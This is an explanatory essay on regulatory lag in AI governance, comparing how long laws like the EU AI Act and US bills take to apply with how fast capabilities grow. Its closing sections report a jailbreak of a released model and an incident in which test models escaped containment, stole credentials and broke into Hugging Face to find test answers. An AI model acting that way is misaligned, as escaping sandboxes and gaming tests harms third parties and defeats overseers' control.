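# The pacing problem in AI: how regulatory delay compares with the speed of capability growth

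## What are the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma?

Officials and courts apply a law about a technology for years after a legislature writes it, while engineers keep changing the technology and scientists keep learning about it. A well-known example of a law becoming outdated this way is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to American food law that banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or in animal tests. When Congress wrote it, carcinogens seemed to be rare substances that manufacturers could keep out of food altogether. Soon afterwards, animal tests at very high doses suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some form of cancer, and that almost every additive contained traces of a carcinogen. The federal food and environment agencies tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly refused, ruling that only Congress could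 change the statute. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after passing the clause.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law and institutions meant to govern it. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. Writers on AI policy often cite the two together, as Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) do in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They are different problems, though, and solving one may not solve the other.

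### Speed and knowledge

The pacing problem arises when innovation "outpaces the ability of laws and regulations to keep up", as a 2018 essay in The Bridge, an online policy magazine, describes it. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, borrows a sharper version from the writer Larry Downes, who says that technology can change exponentially while social, economic and legal systems tend to change in small steps. Both versions are about relative speed, and neither assumes that regulators lack knowledge. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, for example, the appeals court complained in 2001 that it was judging conduct six years old, and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The judges had a long record of evidence, but they could not go back to the market in which the conduct had taken place.

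Collingridge named two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. Somebody must know that the effects exist or are coming, and it must be possible to change the technology to avoid them. The dilemma is that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Chesterman gives the example of a 1906 British Royal Commission on the risks of motor cars, whose members thought the chief danger was the dust the cars threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and efforts to cut them face economic and political obstacles. Faster lawmaking in 1906 would not have helped, because a law based on the Commission's findings would have addressed dust.

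*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why knowledge of a technology's effects comes so late and why the dilemma is hard to escape. Early technologies are still changing, and their effects show only once people build them into products, deploy them at scale and make them part of the economy. The same process makes a technology hard to change, so anyone who waits for the harm to show also lets the technology become somewhat entrenched.

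The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma can each exist without the other. A legislature that could pass any rule and have everyone obey it within a day would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma. In a technology's early years it would not know what to forbid, and later it could forbid the right thing only by wrecking whatever people had built on the technology. A slow legislature that could foresee every harm would know what to do from the start, but might still finish too late.

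The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma overlap in practice. Collingridge wrote that control becomes "costly and slow" once the harms are apparent, so slowness is already part of the second half of his dilemma, and Carvão and colleagues describe the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma. Waiting for evidence lengthens the delay, which gives the technology more time to become entrenched. Entrenchment makes the eventual rule more expensive and gives more people a reason to fight it.

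### Where the ideas come from

The oldest modern version is "cultural lag", which the American sociologist William Ogburn set out in *Social Change* in 1922. Ogburn distinguished material culture (factories, machines, raw materials) from what he called adaptive culture (the customs, laws and institutions by which people adjust to material conditions). He hypothesized that material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows, sometimes many years later. He granted that adaptation could come first, but only with a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

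Ogburn also tried to measure the lag, which few of his successors have done. American settlers had cleared forests freely when trees were plentiful and people few. He estimated that the country should have begun an extensive conservation movement around 1875, but it did not do so before 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. He acknowledged that both dates were uncertain, since some conservation would have made sense early in the 1800s and the country had arguably still not fully adopted the new policy when he wrote. Any estimate of regulatory delay has the same problem, because someone has to decide when the delay began.

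Collingridge published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, including his remedy of keeping decisions about technology easy to reverse.

The phrase "pacing problem" reached the AI literature largely through Arizona State University, where an ethics centre funded the first years of what its members called the Pacing Project. The project led to a book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), in which legal scholars, ethicists and engineers describe the gap and propose ways to close it. Gary Marchant, a professor of law, makes the central argument in his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argues that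 technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under increasingly outdated rules and others with no meaningful oversight at all.

Marchant gave figures to show that technology was accelerating. The number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 18 to 24 months, the cost of sequencing DNA had fallen 100,000-fold in a decade, and scientific citations on nanotechnology had been doubling every 2.4 years. To show that law was slowing, he examined legislatures, courts and regulatory agencies. Legislatures take up only a few issues per session, often after a disaster, and may then leave a statute unchanged for decades; every American environmental statute was past its stated date for renewal. Courts are designed to follow precedent. Regulatory agencies have to produce more and more analysis before a rule will survive in court, a process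 that administrative lawyers call ossification.

He added that legislators often write as if conditions will not change. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to impose tougher duties on states the further they exceeded the existing ozone limit. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed the limit and how it was measured, so the graduated duties no longer made sense, and a long period of litigation and rewriting followed.

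The chapter's evidence about technology consists of measurements over time, but its evidence about law is mostly cases and quotations from many experts in nanotechnology, genetics and computing who agree that the law is behind. Marchant calls his examples anecdotal and acknowledges that scholars dispute the extent of ossification. The chapter includes no data over time showing that the average law took longer to make in 2010 than in 1980.

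The technological series also have a weakness, since they do not measure legal problems. A chip with twice as many transistors may raise no new legal question. Worldwide patent applications, a broader measure that Marchant also cites, grew by 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, a rate at which they would double in about 15 years. That pace seems manageable for a parliament. The 2011 argument therefore makes a good case that particular rules in particular fields have lagged by years or decades, but a weaker case that the gap is widening in general. Some legal scholars doubt that law lags in the way the phrase suggests. Marchant also acknowledges exceptions, including that premature rules can lock in an inferior technology and that law is valuable as a source of stability.

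In his introduction to the volume that Marchant and colleagues edited, Andrew Askland argues that lawyers should not wait until a technology crosses some threshold of impact before paying attention to it. If they start late, they have more to learn at once, which causes delay and uncertainty just when the product is ready. Starting early may also let them influence the design while it is still changing, before other systems come to depend on it. This second reason is a response to the Collingridge dilemma, but it holds only to the extent that somebody can tell at that early stage which features of the design will matter.

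### The parts of regulatory lag

Regulatory lag, written L, is the time from the first usable warning of a danger to the day a response reduces that danger. It has four successive parts.

| Part of L | Begins with | Ends when | Counterpart in monetary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | the first usable warning | those with power to act accept that the danger is real | inside lag |
| Decision lag | that acceptance | they adopt a rule | inside lag |
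| Implementation lag | adoption of the rule | the rule comes into force | outside lag |
| Compliance lag | entry into force | those whom the rule binds obey it and the danger falls | outside lag |

The last column refers to an older idea from economics. In 1948 Milton Friedman divided the delay of economic policy into the time before anyone recognises a need for action, the time before the authorities act, and the time before their action affects the economy. Economists came to call the first two together the inside lag and the third the outside lag. A central bank can change its interest rate in an afternoon and then wait a year or more for the effect, whereas a legislature can spend years on the inside lag alone. Friedman's worry still applies to legislation, because the conditions that prompted a policy may have changed by the time it takes effect.

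Each part of the lag has its own causes, so it helps to separate them. Ogburn's main case was compensation for workers hurt by industrial machinery. Germany had a scheme in 1884, so the remedy existed long before American states adopted theirs. Among the causes of lag that Ogburn listed, two were causes of decision lag. State legislatures met only every two years, and one class felt the need for the law while representatives of the whole population had to pass it. The Delaney Clause is another case of decision lag, since regulators saw the problem decades before Congress amended the statute.

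Suppose recognition takes six months, decision two years, implementation one year and compliance another six months. L is then four years. Perfect monitoring would remove the recognition lag, but L would still be three and a half years. L is shorter than the sum of its parts when they do not follow in strict order. For example, companies may start to comply before a rule is in force, or lawmakers may have a draft ready before the warning comes.

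Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, distinguishes three delays for robots that run on general AI models. Observational lag is the time until deployments and their effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. A new enforceable duty, a formal regulatory review or money that reaches people counts as a substantive response, but a public statement or a preliminary consultation does not. Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of help for the affected workers or regions.

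The first of these is close to recognition lag, and the second covers the decision and some of what follows. Distributive lag has no counterpart in the table because it concerns compensation for people who have already lost something. Compensation suits job losses but not a catastrophe, where a response is meant to prevent the loss. On measurement, Liu cautions that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see and still lag badly if reporting covers only a small share of them.

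### Doubling time, hazard and the danger window

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If its doubling time is D, then over a delay of length L it doubles L/D times, growing by a factor of $2^{L/D}$.

Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the length of those tasks doubles every six months. After a three-year delay, the length will have doubled six times, to 64 hours. After eighteen months, it will be 8 hours, so halving the delay reduces the result by a factor of eight. If the length doubles every three months instead, it will reach 4,096 hours after three years, or roughly two years of full-time work. By contrast, a system that gained only one hour every six months would reach seven hours in three years. The comparison between law and technology therefore depends on the ratio of the delay (L)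 to the doubling time (D). Four years is a short time to make a law, but whether it is short relative to the technology depends on how fast the technology changes.

A doubling time depends on what is being measured. In Marchant's figures, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years and the number of transistors on a chip every two years or less, although both are used to represent the progress of science and technology. A doubling in what a system can do also does not imply a doubling in the danger it poses. The danger could grow more slowly than the capability, or stay near zero until the capability reaches some threshold and then jump.

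We can measure the danger by its hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. With a steady hazard of 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 9.6%. This is slightly less than 10% because each year's risk counts only if no catastrophe happened in the earlier years. The danger window, T, runs from the first warning until a response can no longer help, either because the danger has passed or because the harm is irreversible.

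Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one lasts months or less. If the danger is mainly confined to this transition, a fast takeoff means a short period of danger and probably a short doubling time as well.

These terms make it possible to ask how much protection is lost when a response arrives late, which is a more exact question than whether law is too slow. A response's protective value is the amount by which it lowers the total risk over the danger window. The response keeps all of that value if it takes effect at the first warning and none of it if L is longer than T. Between those extremes, the loss depends on L, T and when the hazard falls, since a delay during the safer early part of the window loses far less protection than an equally long delay during the most dangerous part.

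## How long does it take to make a law and bring it into effect?

Legislatures publish the dates on which they receive, amend and adopt bills, so anyone can calculate a law's decision and implementation lags. Recognition is harder to date, as Ogburn found with forest conservation, and compliance can be observed only once inspectors start checking. Counting from the formal proposal to the day a duty becomes binding leaves out both recognition and compliance, so it usually underestimates L.

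A European law often "enters into force" before companies have to obey it. Each duty has its own date of application, which may be years later. The implementation lag ends on the date of application, because before then the duty reduces the danger only to the extent that companies comply early.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems used in sensitive areas such as education, employment, border control and critical infrastructure, and others are built into products such as lifts and toys. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the large models that can do many kinds of task.

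The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 40 months later, on 1 August 2024. Under the original schedule, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2027.

The Commission's AI Office took on its full enforcement role for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, a newsletter from the legal technology company HaystackID. Developers who put a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Such a model could therefore remain outside the duties until more than six years after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

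In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would move the high-risk dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the changes its members adopted on 26 March 2026. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in early May, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the Council's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the signature to 8 July, publication to 24 July and entry into force to 27 July. The amendments therefore took effect six days before the stand-alone duties would have started to apply.

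The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force instead of the original 24. The duties for systems in products start on 2 August 2028, after 48 months instead of 36. These dates are more than six and a half years and more than seven years after the 2021 proposal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's calendar, public authorities' high-risk systems have until August 2030, and certain large EU computer systems have until the end of that year.

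### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The official explanation is that the preparations were late. The Act sets out its requirements in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to give companies a recognised way of meeting them. In the Omnibus text, the Council cites delays in preparing those standards. When the European Commission made the proposal, it also said that member states had been late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would assess systems, and that companies lacked guidance and compliance tools. It warned that going ahead anyway could significantly raise compliance costs.

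The Commission caused some of this delay. It missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. This was the second missed deadline, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, and officials said they needed more time to take in comments. A company unsure whether its product was high-risk would have had six months at most to find out, redesign the product and get it assessed.

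The delay also had a political reason. The Omnibus was part of a wider campaign to cut regulatory burdens and make European companies more competitive. EU leaders had called for that campaign in 2024, before the standards became a pressing problem for the high-risk deadline. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that industry had been calling for the delay because standards and guidelines were late. Since both motives led to the same request, the published record does not show how much each one mattered.

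The Commission expects standards and other tools to be ready before the duties apply under the new dates. But the legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties could still apply first if the standards are late again. A second postponement might also be easier to get, because companies have now seen a deadline moved a few days before it was due. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 paid for compliance sooner than their competitors had to.

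Faster voting in 2021 or 2022 would have brought the Act into force sooner, but it would not by itself have produced the standards or the national authorities. This work depends partly on the final text, and the Act can apply on schedule only if all of it is finished in time. Some of the apparent legislative delay is therefore due to a shortage of people to do the work that follows the vote. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a New York Times report that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people and its scientific panel on frontier models (the most capable general models) had no members until June 2026.

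The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with about 40 for the Act. The European Commission remarked on the speed when negotiators reached their deal five months after the proposal. The comparison is not quite fair, because amending a law is a smaller job than writing one, companies rarely fight a measure that gives them more time, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone to finish. Still, the same institutions can pass a law on AI in well under a year when they want to.

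The Omnibus also added one new prohibition, on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It applies from 2 December 2026, about five months after the Council's final vote and little more than a year after the Commission proposed the package. Companies can comply by withdrawing a feature or blocking the output, which takes less preparation than the risk management, documentation and formal assessment that the high-risk duties require. A simple prohibition may therefore take effect years before a detailed regime. However, lawmakers have to know in advance exactly what to forbid, which is the central difficulty in the Collingridge dilemma.

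### Federal law in the United States

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, mainly to identify which risks and industries they cover. The documents' last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The paper also notes that Congress took more than a year to enact several measures after they were proposed. It names three: a provision on National Weather Service research fellowships that lists AI as a possible topic (664 days), an act on AI training for government purchasing staff (445 days), and a provision on systems for countering human trafficking (435 days).

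The researchers picked these examples to show that delays can be long, so they can't be used to estimate the average. The delays may well be longer than is usual for minor federal provisions, but a law that restricts AI companies could easily take longer still. None of the three examples places a duty on an AI developer, and an industry is very unlikely to lobby against a fellowship programme for hydrologists.

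Congress can also act quickly. In September 2026 four senators, two from each party, introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which shortens environmental reviews for projects including power plants, transmission lines and data centres. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33, according to *Přijde záplava datacenter?* (2026) in the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz. The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026), which said the president was expected to sign the bill. A major bill went through both chambers in at most three months. Counting from the date of introduction may slightly understate the time it took, since sponsors often negotiate for a long time before they publish a text.

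The two best-known bills on frontier AI safety have moved more slowly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require developers of the most expensive systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

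Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the broader FRONTIER Act on the same day. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would impose duties to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Parekh notes that the sponsors had written a first draft in April. By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill.

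The table sets these lags side by side, with the position of pending bills as of 4 December 2026.

| Measure | Formal proposal | From proposal to law | From law to binding duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, full enforcement on general-purpose models | April 2021 | about 40 months | 24 months | about 64 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | about 40 months | 40 months (originally 24) | about 80 months |
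| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | about 40 months | 48 months (originally 36) | about 88 months |
| EU ban on AI systems for abusive sexual images | November 2025 (the Omnibus as a whole) | about 8 months | about 4 months | just over 12 months |
| US provision on weather research fellowships | before enactment by 664 days | about 22 months | no duty on AI developers | – |
| US act on AI training for purchasing staff | before enactment by 445 days | about 15 months | no duty on AI developers | – |
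| US provision on countering human trafficking | before enactment by 435 days | about 14 months | no duty on AI developers | – |
| US permitting act | September 2026 | at most 3 months to pass Congress | varies by provision | – |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | more than 4 months, still pending | agency rules due 90 days after enactment | unknown |
| US FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | more than 4 months, still pending | depends on the final text | unknown |

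The Kill Switch Act gives the department 90 days to write rules, but the Commission's record with its guidelines is a reason to be cautious about such deadlines. If Marchant is right that courts demand more and more analysis from American agencies, rules written that quickly might also be easy to challenge.

### Procedure and disagreement

A bill would take some time to pass even if everyone whose consent it needs agreed from the start. Staff have to draft the text, committees have to meet, and both chambers have to vote on the same wording. The permitting act suggests that these steps can be finished within three months in Congress, even for a long and technical bill. Environmental groups and some House Democratic leaders opposed that bill, so a measure with no opponents might go faster. Most of the time a bill takes beyond this minimum is due to disagreement or to waiting behind other business.

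Procedural delay and delay from disagreement need different remedies. More staff or a fast-track timetable would shorten the procedural part, but neither would help much with a bill that the president intends to veto. Delay from disagreement can also continue indefinitely, since opponents who can block a bill this year can usually block it again next year.

American legislative procedure allows disagreement to cause unusually long delays. In the Senate, a minority can keep debate going indefinitely (the filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. These rules cause little delay when nearly everyone agrees, but they raise the number of people supporters have to persuade when opinion splits.

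Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, but probably not by enough to overcome a filibuster or a veto. From January, they will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If all Democrats voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Donald Trump opposes binding rules on AI. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that he said before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto" if he lost Congress, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

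Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to slow the development of the most advanced AI, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Several Republican senators have led efforts to regulate AI, and Wiblin cites polling in which almost 80% of Republicans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He is much less hopeful about winning the two thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto, and thinks supporters could do so at present only by weakening the rules until they did little. Since Wiblin is arguing for strong legislation, his pessimism about an override is perhaps better evidence than his optimism about overcoming a filibuster.

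The veto is only part of the explanation, because supporters of the FRONTIER Act also disagree about preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would bar states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. In November Trahan published an outline that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to this and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Lieu would also reject a law that sets a ceiling on what states can require.

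A dispute over whether a federal standard should replace state AI laws has been holding up federal law for some time. Technology companies want one national standard in place of many state ones. Most supporters of state laws would accept a federal standard only if it were at least as strict as those laws, and the companies hope to avoid one that strict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

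The Kill Switch Act's delay is more puzzling, because the bill's basic idea has support in both parties. At an event on 8 October, Lieu and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, both endorsed a duty to keep a shutdown capability but opposed slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk. Yet Parekh reports that Lieu had been unable to attract enough interest in his bill after the Hugging Face breach. The delay seems to come largely from competing demands on Congress's limited time. In early December, Congress was also trying to agree on government funding before existing funding ran out on 11 December.

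Elections add to the delay. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported on 16 September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms. A day earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and Trump still opposed regulation. At the time, Guthrie and Lieu hoped for a targeted bill in the "lame duck" session between the elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Bills that have not passed by that date lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

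The new majority may also add some delay. Lau and colleagues note that House Democrats have considered a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their committees' authority. But either chamber can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. Hearings put no new obligations on companies, though they could shorten the recognition lag by revealing what companies know about their own systems.

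### Must-pass bills

Congress can avoid a veto by attaching a measure to a bill that the president cannot easily refuse. The main example is the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants more defence spending and continued funding for the war with Iran.

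Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that three measures on AI chips cleared the last obstacle to joining the US defence bill on 3 December 2026. Together they would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, make it possible to track where chips go, and limit exports of chipmaking machines. The measures had been under discussion for months, and gained momentum in November from a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. On 4 December neither chamber had passed the final defence bill, so the measures were not law. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on AI either.

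Export controls on chips fit easily into the annual defence bill, and many members of both parties already wanted them. Duties on American companies to test their models may be harder to win support for. The bill also comes round only once a year. In 2025 Nvidia, with support from the White House, led a campaign that got an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's bill, and supporters had to wait about a year for the next one. A proposal that narrowly misses the bill can therefore lose twelve months, even if opinion shifts in its favour a few weeks later.

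### State laws

States can move faster than Congress, partly because one party often controls both the legislature and the governor's office. In Connecticut, a committee held a hearing on a broad AI bill, SB 5, on 4 March 2026. By 7 May, about nine weeks later, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, was asking the governor to veto the bill, but he signed it. Lau and colleagues expect that states may continue to outpace Congress, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

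A law that passes early may not last. Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024, but in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. At the time, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the federal Justice Department were suing over the original law, and no court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Measuring only the time to the first signature would count Colorado as an early success and miss the loss of some protections two years later.

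### The bills that never pass

Average enactment times are biased because they leave out bills that fail, which have no enactment date. The same trade association counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 11.6%, became law. The association opposes many state AI laws and has an interest in showing how numerous they are, but even with a generous correction to its count, most bills would still have no enactment date.

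Suppose supporters introduce a measure once a year, and each attempt has an independent 11.6% chance of passing. On average they will need between eight and nine attempts (1/0.116), so they should expect more than seven failed years before the one in which the bill passes. If the successful bill then takes four months, the official record will show a lag of four months, which excludes the years of failed attempts.

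Real bills do not follow this pattern exactly. Many of the 1,134 probably duplicated one another, and legislators introduce some bills mainly to make a point. Supporters also learn from failure, and public opinion can change. A serious proposal with strong backing would have a much better chance than 11.6%. But the direction of the error is clear, and the error is probably largest for measures that would most restrict powerful companies, since these attract the most opposition and are the most likely to fail at first.

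Statisticians treat a pending bill as an incomplete observation, so the correct entry for the Kill Switch Act in December 2026 is "more than four months". Leaving the bill out would make Congress look faster than it is. Reintroducing a bill can also make lawmaking look faster. If the FRONTIER Act lapses in January and passes later under a new number, its official history will begin in 2027, although its sponsors started drafting it in April 2026.

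## How fast can governments and companies act in an emergency?

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will start to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed them, and even the American permitting act took up to three months to pass Congress. A fast takeoff could be over before either kind of law took effect. In that case, the shortest delay governments and companies can manage matters more than the usual one, and past emergencies suggest how short that delay can be.

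### Emergencies before AI

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took 45 days to pass the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. The Justice Department had a draft ready in about a week, partly because it could reuse ideas that Congress had rejected in the 1990s. Hardly anyone wanted to be seen opposing the bill, and the Senate passed it 98 to 1.

The bank rescue of 2008 was faster. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and President Bush signed the rescue law 18 days later, on 3 October, although the House had voted down an earlier version on 29 September. Treasury officials had outlined a plan in April, after another investment bank, Bear Stearns, nearly collapsed in March. The Treasury first bought bank shares on 28 October, 43 days after Lehman failed. By then it had dropped its original plan to buy bad mortgage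 assets. Congress had worded the law broadly, so the Treasury could switch to buying shares without a new vote.

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 people. It used powers it already had, and many other countries had acted a day or two earlier. But another 737 MAX, flown by Lion Air, had crashed in October 2018. In both crashes, the same flight-control software had pushed the plane's nose down. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

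Regulatory lag starts at the first usable warning, so L for the grounding was 135 days, not three. If Bear Stearns was the first usable warning in 2008, L for the bank rescue was more than seven months. Counting from the disaster makes governments look faster than they are, because a disaster on that scale ends the recognition lag by itself. These are also famous cases in which governments did act, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is usual.

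### The export controls of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The main source for the hours that followed is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources. Officials spent much of Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government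 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Recognition and decision together took less than a day from Amazon's warning, and implementation took under five hours.

The government could move this fast because it already had the power to restrict a single company's products by letter. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had sent such letters to Nvidia the year before, about products bound for China. The power was not well suited to the danger, because the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not American criminals. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time.

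It is also unclear how much danger there was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws when Anthropic tested the method in Amazon's report, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. If Anthropic is right, the order removed very little danger. But it took effect within a day, so it is still good evidence of how quickly the government can get a model withdrawn.

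It is less clear whether the government would act as quickly against another company. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration since February, when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and some observers saw the order as further punishment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

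The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In that time Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier has also increased the number of harmless coding requests that are blocked.

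### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of how people respond to a real loss of control. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used an outside account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack code. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's network. Its staff connected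 that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found credentials that Hugging Face already knew an attacker had taken.

OpenAI's recognition lag was about 11 days, counting from 9 July, and its decision lag was a matter of hours. It blocked the test on 20 July, reported that the models involved were shut down by 23 July, and stopped all training of the internal research model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that the earlier shutdown had missed.

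OpenAI's slowness in recognizing the break-in did some damage. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found keys and code that the first group had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had found the break-in a week earlier, it could have removed those files first.

Longer pauses followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the latest models the company intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, 39 days after it linked its agents to the attack. Separately, it slowed work on a model called Astra on 7 August because of the model's hacking ability. The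 government did not order the slowdown. OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

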